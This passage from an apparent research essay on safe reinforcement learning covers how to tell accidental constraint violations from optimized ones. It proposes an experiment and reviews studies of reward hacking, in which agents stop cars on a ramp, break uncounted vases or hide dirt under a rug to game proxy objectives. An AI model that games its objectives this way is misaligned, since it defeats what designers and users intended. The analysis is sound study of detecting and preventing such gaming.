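where $w_k$ is fresh random noise and $a$ is the fraction of the deviation that remains after one step. With a margin of $2\sigma$, the drone is unsafe on 2.3% of steps for any $a$, but the average run lasts 3.4 steps when $a = 0.95$ and 7.5 steps when $a = 0.99$. A run of eight unsafe steps could easily be an accident in a slow system. The right comparison is with the runs of a baseline controller that has the same dynamics and disturbances.

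In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker define a measure based on these runs, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They keep the highest value in each batch of episodes, then average these values over the batches in one third of training. In their experiments, they average only the worst 10% of batches.

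EMCC can distinguish methods that look the same on total cost. On the hardest level of a simple navigation task, two methods were each unsafe on 11% of steps over all of training. In the last third of training, one had an EMCC of 0.20 and the other 0.50, so the second stayed unsafe for much longer at a stretch.

A low EMCC doesn't mean that violations are accidental, though. On another level of the same task, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the unsafe region to the most rewarding spot. Its average cost was 9 against a limit of 5, and its return was −4.2, compared with −11.6 for the best method within the limit. This violation looks clearly optimized, but its EMCC in the last third of training was only 0.18, the lowest of the five methods. That equals nine unsafe steps in a 50-step episode. EMCC measures how prolonged a violation is, and the robot's run of unsafe steps was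 short because it took the shortest route through the region.

### Why the three patterns don't multiply

Whether combining patterns from published results can replace a new experiment depends partly on whether those patterns are independent. Suppose that costs cluster at the limit, violations rise with reward, and violations recur across seeds. Suppose also that each pattern appears in 80% of cases where training for reward has pushed the average cost over the limit, and in 20% of other cases. Each pattern is then four times as likely in the first kind of case as in the second. If the patterns were independent, all three together would be $4^3 = 64$ times as likely.

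But they often have the same cause. A well-trained policy that obeys a binding limit can show all three patterns at once, as the half-and-half policy in the two-route example does. If the same 20% of the other cases produce all three patterns, and the same 80% of the optimized cases do, then all three together are only $0.8/0.2 = 4$ times as likely. The second and third patterns add nothing. The correct calculation is

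$$\mathbb{P}(A,B,C \mid H) = \mathbb{P}(A \mid H)\;\mathbb{P}(B \mid A,H)\;\mathbb{P}(C \mid A,B,H),$$

where $H$ is an explanation and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the patterns. The last two factors may be close to 1 under every explanation. Nobody has estimated them for these benchmarks, so the true strength of the combined evidence could lie anywhere between these extremes, or even outside them.

### A crossed design

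An experiment that sets the reward itself avoids this problem. Suppose a drone follows a path that runs 0.2 m inside a boundary for 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each step beyond it. The experimenter varies three things:

- the reward for crossing, which is either a bonus on each unsafe step (on) or nothing (off)
- the disturbance, with $\sigma$ equal to 0.05 m (low) or 0.1 m (high)
- the cost limit, which is 25, 50 or 100

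The path stays in the same place throughout. Moving it over the boundary would also create an incentive to cross, but it would put the drone closer to the edge and so increase accidental crossings too.

Training a constrained method in all 12 conditions with ten seeds each takes 120 runs, far fewer than the 2,480 in the study by Spoor and colleagues. For a given seed, every condition uses the same starting positions and the same sequence of disturbances, though the size of the disturbances can differ, so the analysis can compare conditions within each seed.

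The table lists invented average costs for the limits of 25, 50 and 100, in that order. The noise figures come from the margin model, with a margin of $4\sigma$ under low disturbance and $2\sigma$ under high disturbance.

| Reward for crossing | Disturbance | Noise only | Optimized, accurate learning | Optimized, cost underestimated by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Low | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
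| Off | High | 23, 23, 23 | 23, 23, 23 | 23, 23, 23 |
| On | Low | 0, 0, 0 | 25, 50, 100 | 31, 63, 125 |
| On | High | 23, 23, 23 | 25, 50, 100 | 31, 63, 125 |

With the high disturbance and a limit of 25, the expected cost is 23 if violations are noise and 25 if they are optimized. An ordinary benchmark result could hardly distinguish the two. The higher limits separate them, because accidents don't become more common when the limit rises.

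This suggests a single number for the main analysis. For each seed, calculate how much the cost rises per unit of extra limit with the reward on, then subtract the same slope with the reward off:

$$S = \frac{\big(C_{100}-C_{25}\big)_{\text{on}} - \big(C_{100}-C_{25}\big)_{\text{off}}}{75}.$$

$S$ should be 0 if the violations are noise, 1 if they come from accurate optimization, and 1.25 if they come from optimization with costs underestimated by 20%. A drone that cannot steer away from the boundary would also give $S = 0$, but its cost would stay high even with the reward off and the disturbance low.

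Suppose the costs averaged over ten seeds are 31 and 118 with the reward on and 22 and 23 with it off, all under the high disturbance. Then $S = (87 - 1)/75 \approx 1.15$. If $S$ has a standard deviation of 0.15 across seeds, its 95% interval runs from about 1.04 to 1.25. That interval would rule out noise as the only explanation and would count against accurate optimization. The next step would be to compare the method's estimated costs with the measured ones.

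The experimenter should specify the analysis before training starts, including the formula for $S$, the number of seeds, which policy to test from each run, and how to treat runs that fail to learn. With 12 conditions and several possible measures, someone who looked at the results first could probably find a comparison to support any of the explanations.

The bonus tests how a method responds to a known incentive. To test the incentive in an existing task, the experimenter would keep the task's own reward as the "on" version and create the "off" version by applying a series of deductions, like those described earlier for hazard crossings.

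### The closest published test

A limited search found no published study that crosses all three factors. The closest is *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), which deliberately gave robots paths that leave the safe region and tested ten seeds with 1,000 episodes each. Its simulators had no disturbances, so physical noise cannot explain the violations, though training can still vary between seeds.

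In one task, a vehicle had to follow a wavy path that swung 2.5 m to each side, while its lane extended only 1.8 m. A vehicle that followed the path exactly inside the lane, and stayed at the lane's edge whenever the path went outside, would have a root-mean-square sideways error of about 0.35 m. A vehicle that left the lane could reduce that error to zero, so there is in principle an incentive to cross.

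| Method | Episodes with no violation | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m |
| Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.53 m |

Raising SAC's penalty removed every violation and doubled the tracking error, as one would expect if the violations had been earning reward. But Yun and colleagues' method, which only allows actions that leave a safe way back, tracked as well as low-penalty SAC without any violations. SAC was therefore breaking the limit to reach an accuracy that a better controller could reach safely. CPO's violations look like failed learning, since it tracked worst and once strayed 77 m out of bounds.

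SAC's results were similar on a second task, in which a drone flies a vertical loop that rises 0.5 m above a ceiling. The higher penalty raised the share of safe episodes from 47% to 99.9%.

These experiments vary the penalty and remove the disturbance, but every path rewards crossing the constraint boundary. They therefore cannot show how many violations the same methods would produce through poor learning alone. Adding a version in which crossing earns nothing, run with and without disturbances, would supply most of the missing evidence.

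## When is an optimized violation also goal-directed?

Training can make a violation more frequent without producing a policy that pursues it. A goal-directed policy would look for another way to keep the gain if the first stopped working, and it might track the cost limit and work around it. The three patterns are weak evidence of either behavior. They can also miss optimized harm, because a policy that exploits a gap in the cost function may have no recorded violations.

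Suppose a robot reaches its goals faster by taking harmful shortcuts. One could make four claims about it, roughly in order of strength:

1. Training favoured the shortcuts, so there would be fewer of them if they had earned less.
2. The policy exploits a gap between the cost function and what the designer meant. For example, the robot drives through vases that the designer cares about but the cost function doesn't count.
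3. The policy adapts its means to keep the gain. If someone walls off the vases, the robot finds another harmful shortcut.
4. The policy represents the limit and works around it. The robot keeps a rough count of its cost and switches from hazards to vases when the count approaches 25.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the three patterns add |
|---|---|---|
| Training favoured the violation | Retraining with a different reward for it | Some support, once noise and learning errors are unlikely |
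| The policy exploits a gap | A second measure of harm that training never used | Nothing, because the recorded cost omits the harm |
| The policy adapts its means | New circumstances for the finished policy | Nothing, because they come from unchanged conditions |
| The policy represents the limit | Tests of the network's internal state | A hint at most, if single episodes pile up exactly at the limit |

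### Harm that the cost function leaves out

Safety Gym's easier Goal tasks have a real gap of this kind, because their recorded cost leaves out the vase. Adding a third route to the two-route example shows how such a gap affects the patterns. This route has a return of 11 and a recorded cost of 10, but taking it smashes vases. A well-trained policy always takes it. The recorded cost is 15 below the limit of 25, so the multiplier falls to zero, no episode exceeds the limit, and every seed looks safe.

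A researcher could catch this with a second cost function that includes the vases and isn't used in training. Harm might then rise with return and recur across seeds, as in two of the three patterns. It wouldn't cluster at 25, because nothing pushes uncounted harm towards a limit. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) measures rewards in a similar way. It adds spurious sources of reward to three simulated robot tasks and reports performance on the intended task separately from the return the robot observes.

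Most evidence on exploited gaps concerns rewards, where researchers call the problem reward hacking. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied it in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed "proxy" rewards, trained policies on them, and scored the policies with a "true" reward that training never used. They also varied network size by two to four orders of magnitude. With five of the nine proxies, stronger optimization lowered the true reward. In four of those cases, the drop came abruptly at a particular network size, along with a visible change in behaviour.

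In one traffic task, the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slows the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stop their cars on the on-ramp. The far more numerous cars on the highway then don't have to brake, so average speed rises while the people on the ramp stay stuck. In the epidemic task, the proxy leaves out political cost, and larger networks impose restrictions before many signs of infection are visible. This keeps both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues judged that the political cost of such early restrictions would be high.

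The abrupt changes matter for safety benchmarks because a cost function that works for a small network may fail for a larger one without much warning. But they don't show that any policy finds another method when its first is blocked. Each network was trained separately, and nobody forced a trained policy to merge and then checked whether it found another way to hold up traffic on the ramp.

In the glucose task, whether giving more insulin counts as exploitation depends on what the designer meant. In Pan and colleagues' version, the true reward is the expense of treatment and the proxy is health risk, so larger networks lose true reward by giving more insulin. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reverses the roles, with patient health as the true reward and a proxy that favours saving money on insulin. Giving more insulin would be exploitation in the first version and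 probably good care in the second, so no statistic of the policy's behaviour could settle which it is.

### Why a good proxy can fail

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. They formalize this with a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A proxy reward $\tilde R$ is "$r$-correlated" with the true reward $R$ if, over the states and actions that the base policy visits,

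$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde J}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-J}{\sigma}\right]=r>0,$$

where $\tilde J$ and $J$ are the two average rewards under the base policy, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

The table gives the median true reward over five seeds (in thousands for traffic and glucose). In the fourth column, training also penalized the policy for visiting states and actions that are rare under the base policy.

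| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all four tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone did worse than not training at all. The penalty prevented this, although the results are for the penalty strength that worked best. A designer who can't observe the true reward would have to choose the strength another way.

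The same reasoning should apply to cost functions. A clumsy robot that enters many hazards probably also hits many vases, so a cost that counts only hazard entries tracks total harm fairly well. Constrained training limits only the hazard entries, so vase collisions may not fall with them, and the correlation can disappear. Checking a cost function against ordinary behaviour is therefore not enough. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that if the base policy never visits a state, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward there could be. Its method trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, and it had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty.

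### Gaps in simulated infrastructure

Designers sometimes foresee that a reward could encourage unwanted behavior. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a controller for heating and cooling valves. Its reward could have included a bonus for using less energy than a target, but the designers set the bonus to zero because a closed valve would earn it while the room became uncomfortable. For power grids, *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns that if most steps have a negative reward, the agent may learn to crash the grid early to avoid further penalties. In a benchmark that counts unsafe steps, an early crash might even lower the count by shortening the episode.

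Both are warnings about a design rather than observed exploits. *RL2Grid* (2025), a power-grid benchmark, does report that agents trained without constraints overloaded the lines. But the benchmark measures overloads, so this is an ordinary recorded violation, like PPO's hazard crossings.

Detecting exploits that nobody foresaw is harder. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured the probability that a detector gives a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The best detector on the epidemic task scored 88% there but 57% on one of the traffic tasks. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

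In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab (2025) ran automated detectors for six kinds of reward hacking on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including simulated robots. The paper's countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests, but Shihab expects them to work less well in practice, partly because of false alarms and because policies can adapt to the detectors.

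### Do constraints only move the specification problem?

If a cost function can have gaps just as a reward can, it isn't obvious what a designer gains by writing one. Laidlaw and colleagues say that constrained training "simply shifts the difficulty of designing a reward function" to specifying constraints and weights. When they released Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues had already addressed the worry that constraints are "simply moving the alignment problem around". Alignment here means getting an agent to do what its user intends.

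Ray and colleagues have three replies. First, any technique for learning a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function. Second, separating the "do"s from the "don't"s gives the learning algorithm information about the structure of the problem, which usually reduces the data it needs. Third, prohibitions should transfer better between tasks. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. They present the advantages in learning and transfer as conjectures, and their benchmark experiments don't test either one.

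Pan and colleagues' nine proxies give a rough idea of how much constraints could help. Four of them gave the right considerations the wrong weights, four measured the wrong thing (like speed instead of commute time), and one measured the right thing in too few places. Constraints can help with wrong weights, since the designer sets a limit and training finds the multiplier. But only one of the five harmful proxies was of this kind. In the other four, the designer would first have had to notice what was missing, and at that point could have added it to the reward instead. (Pan and colleagues built these examples by hand, so the proportions may not be typical.)

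A constraint does seem to work when the designer can specify how the measured objective differs from the intended one. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a cleaning robot on a sensor that can't tell a clean floor from dirt under a rug. The robot covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying undelivered dirt at the end of an episode. The robot trained with this penalty covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches, with the same final sensor score.

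The penalty may not be the only reason the second robot did better. That robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, where new experience overwrote the demonstrations, its performance fell back towards the first robot's. The second robot also finished the test still carrying one piece of dirt, which is one of the two exploits the penalty was meant to prevent.

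Some work supports specifying behaviour through constraints more generally. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that hand-tuning rewards scales poorly as the desired behaviour becomes more complex, and proposes letting designers state how often certain events should happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns both the cost function and the cost limit from preferences.

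Learning can repair a flawed reward directly. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compare the behaviour that such a reward produces with that of a reference policy, then use preferences between the two to correct the reward where it is too high. On benchmarks from Pan and colleagues, with simulated preferences, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

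Ray and colleagues seem right that constraints remove the need to guess a penalty, though their critics also seem right that someone still has to list the harms. Reusing a cost function across tasks also has a downside, since one that doesn't penalize breaking vases won't penalize it in any of those tasks.

### Would the policy adapt?

The third claim is about what a policy would do in other circumstances. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

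Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$. If someone changes the 0.9 to 0.1, and the mouse can learn about the change over repeated trials, it will start choosing left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe won't change if the pipe gets wider, so it isn't an agent.

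Whether an optimized violation is goal-directed can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will keep operating as before. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, but generally not the finished policy.

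By this definition, PPO-Lagrangian is an agent while it trains, because further training will remove hazard crossings if they stop saving time. Once training ends, the policy will keep crossing even if crossings no longer save time, because its network no longer changes. The experiment that varies reward, disturbance and cost limit retrains the policy in every condition, so it would also show adaptation by the training process, not the policy.

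A finished policy can still look adaptable. Because Safety Gym's layouts vary, a trained robot can find shortcuts in arenas it has never seen, but it uses the same rule to choose its actions in each one. A better test of the third claim would change something that stayed constant throughout training, for instance by blocking every familiar kind of shortcut and leaving an unfamiliar one open. Most benchmark policies would probably fail, though Kwon and colleagues' networks, which adapt without retraining, have a better chance.

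### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how goal-directed a policy is with respect to a candidate goal. The score is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified to the extent that it helps predict what the system does.

The goal is a utility function $\mathcal U$. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, they find the most random policy that reaches it. This gives a set of model policies, $\Pi_{\mathcal U}$, ranging from incompetent to perfect. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the real policy $\pi$ than uniform guessing does:

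$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi\in\Pi_{\mathcal U}}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log\hat\pi(D\mid \text{what the policy observes})-\log\tfrac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big].$$

The sum runs over the policy's decisions, and $|D|$ is the number of options at each one. Suppose a mouse knows where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also does so 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2=-0.50$. Guessing between the two options gives $\ln\tfrac12=-0.69$, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options.

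If we count only the choice of route in the two-route example and take return as the candidate goal, the scores are as follows.

| Share of episodes on the fast route | Average cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 25 | 0 |
| 70% | 31 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 40 | 0.69 |

The best policy under a limit of 25 scores 0, because taking each route half the time is indistinguishable from choosing at random. Yet its trips along the fast route are optimized. The 70% policy, which violates the limit, scores lower than the 20% policy, which complies with a limit of 16. Avoiding a goal scores the same as seeking it, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for avoidance. A real robot's steering along either route would add to these scores, since it is much less random than the choice between routes.

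The score also can't identify the goal here. Rescaling the utility doesn't change the score, and with only two outcomes, every utility function that distinguishes between them is a rescaled version of every other. The goals of earning return, increasing cost and keeping each episode's cost under 25 therefore all get the same score. Under the objective PPO-Lagrangian has at the end of training, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, the two routes are equally good, so every policy has a score of 0.

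The measure is more informative when there are more outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a small grid world where wind can blow the agent towards a cliff. The score fell towards 0 as they made more of the agent's actions random. It also fell when they made the goal area larger, since more policies then do well by luck. The measure scores the agent's choices, so it doesn't count a gust that carries the agent over the edge as a decision. This helps distinguish accidents from intentions.

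This method has serious limitations for benchmark robots, though. The score may be intractable to calculate for complex systems, and it describes the policy only under the conditions in which the researcher observed it. The score also depends on which variables the researcher includes, so a policy that aims for vases can have a misleadingly low score if nobody measures damage to them. The method can therefore miss the same harm that the cost function misses.

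*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective, partly because goals can be arbitrarily specific. For example, it is hard to distinguish wanting to win a tennis match from wanting to win it by a certain margin. The paper concludes that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is less of a problem for the first claim, because the benchmark's reward and cost functions supply specific candidate goals. It is a serious problem for the fourth, which requires distinguishing a policy that seeks return from one that seeks return while keeping its recorded cost under 25.

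### Does the policy represent the limit?

A standard PPO-Lagrangian policy receives neither its limit nor its accumulated cost as an input, so it has little opportunity to represent the limit. Policies trained with limits of 25 and 50 may cross hazards at different rates without representing either number. The fourth claim is more plausible for a policy with memory, or for one like Sauté RL's that receives its remaining budget.

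Behaviour alone would be weak evidence even then. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the positions of the agent and its goal, and the next several actions the agent planned to take. For a safety benchmark, one could train a probe to read the remaining budget. But a network can contain information it doesn't use, so the experimenter would also have to alter the internal estimate, or feed the policy a false budget, and see whether its behaviour changes.

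A policy that becomes careful as its budget runs out may represent the limit, but only to obey it. To look for a policy that works around the limit, an experimenter could offer two shortcuts, a fast one through hazards, which count against the budget, and a slightly slower one through vases, which don't. Such a policy would take the hazards when it has 20 units left and the vases when it has 1. If it also heads for the vases when the experimenter falsely sets its budget to 1, the budget drives the choice. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since the policy may never have discovered the route through the vases.
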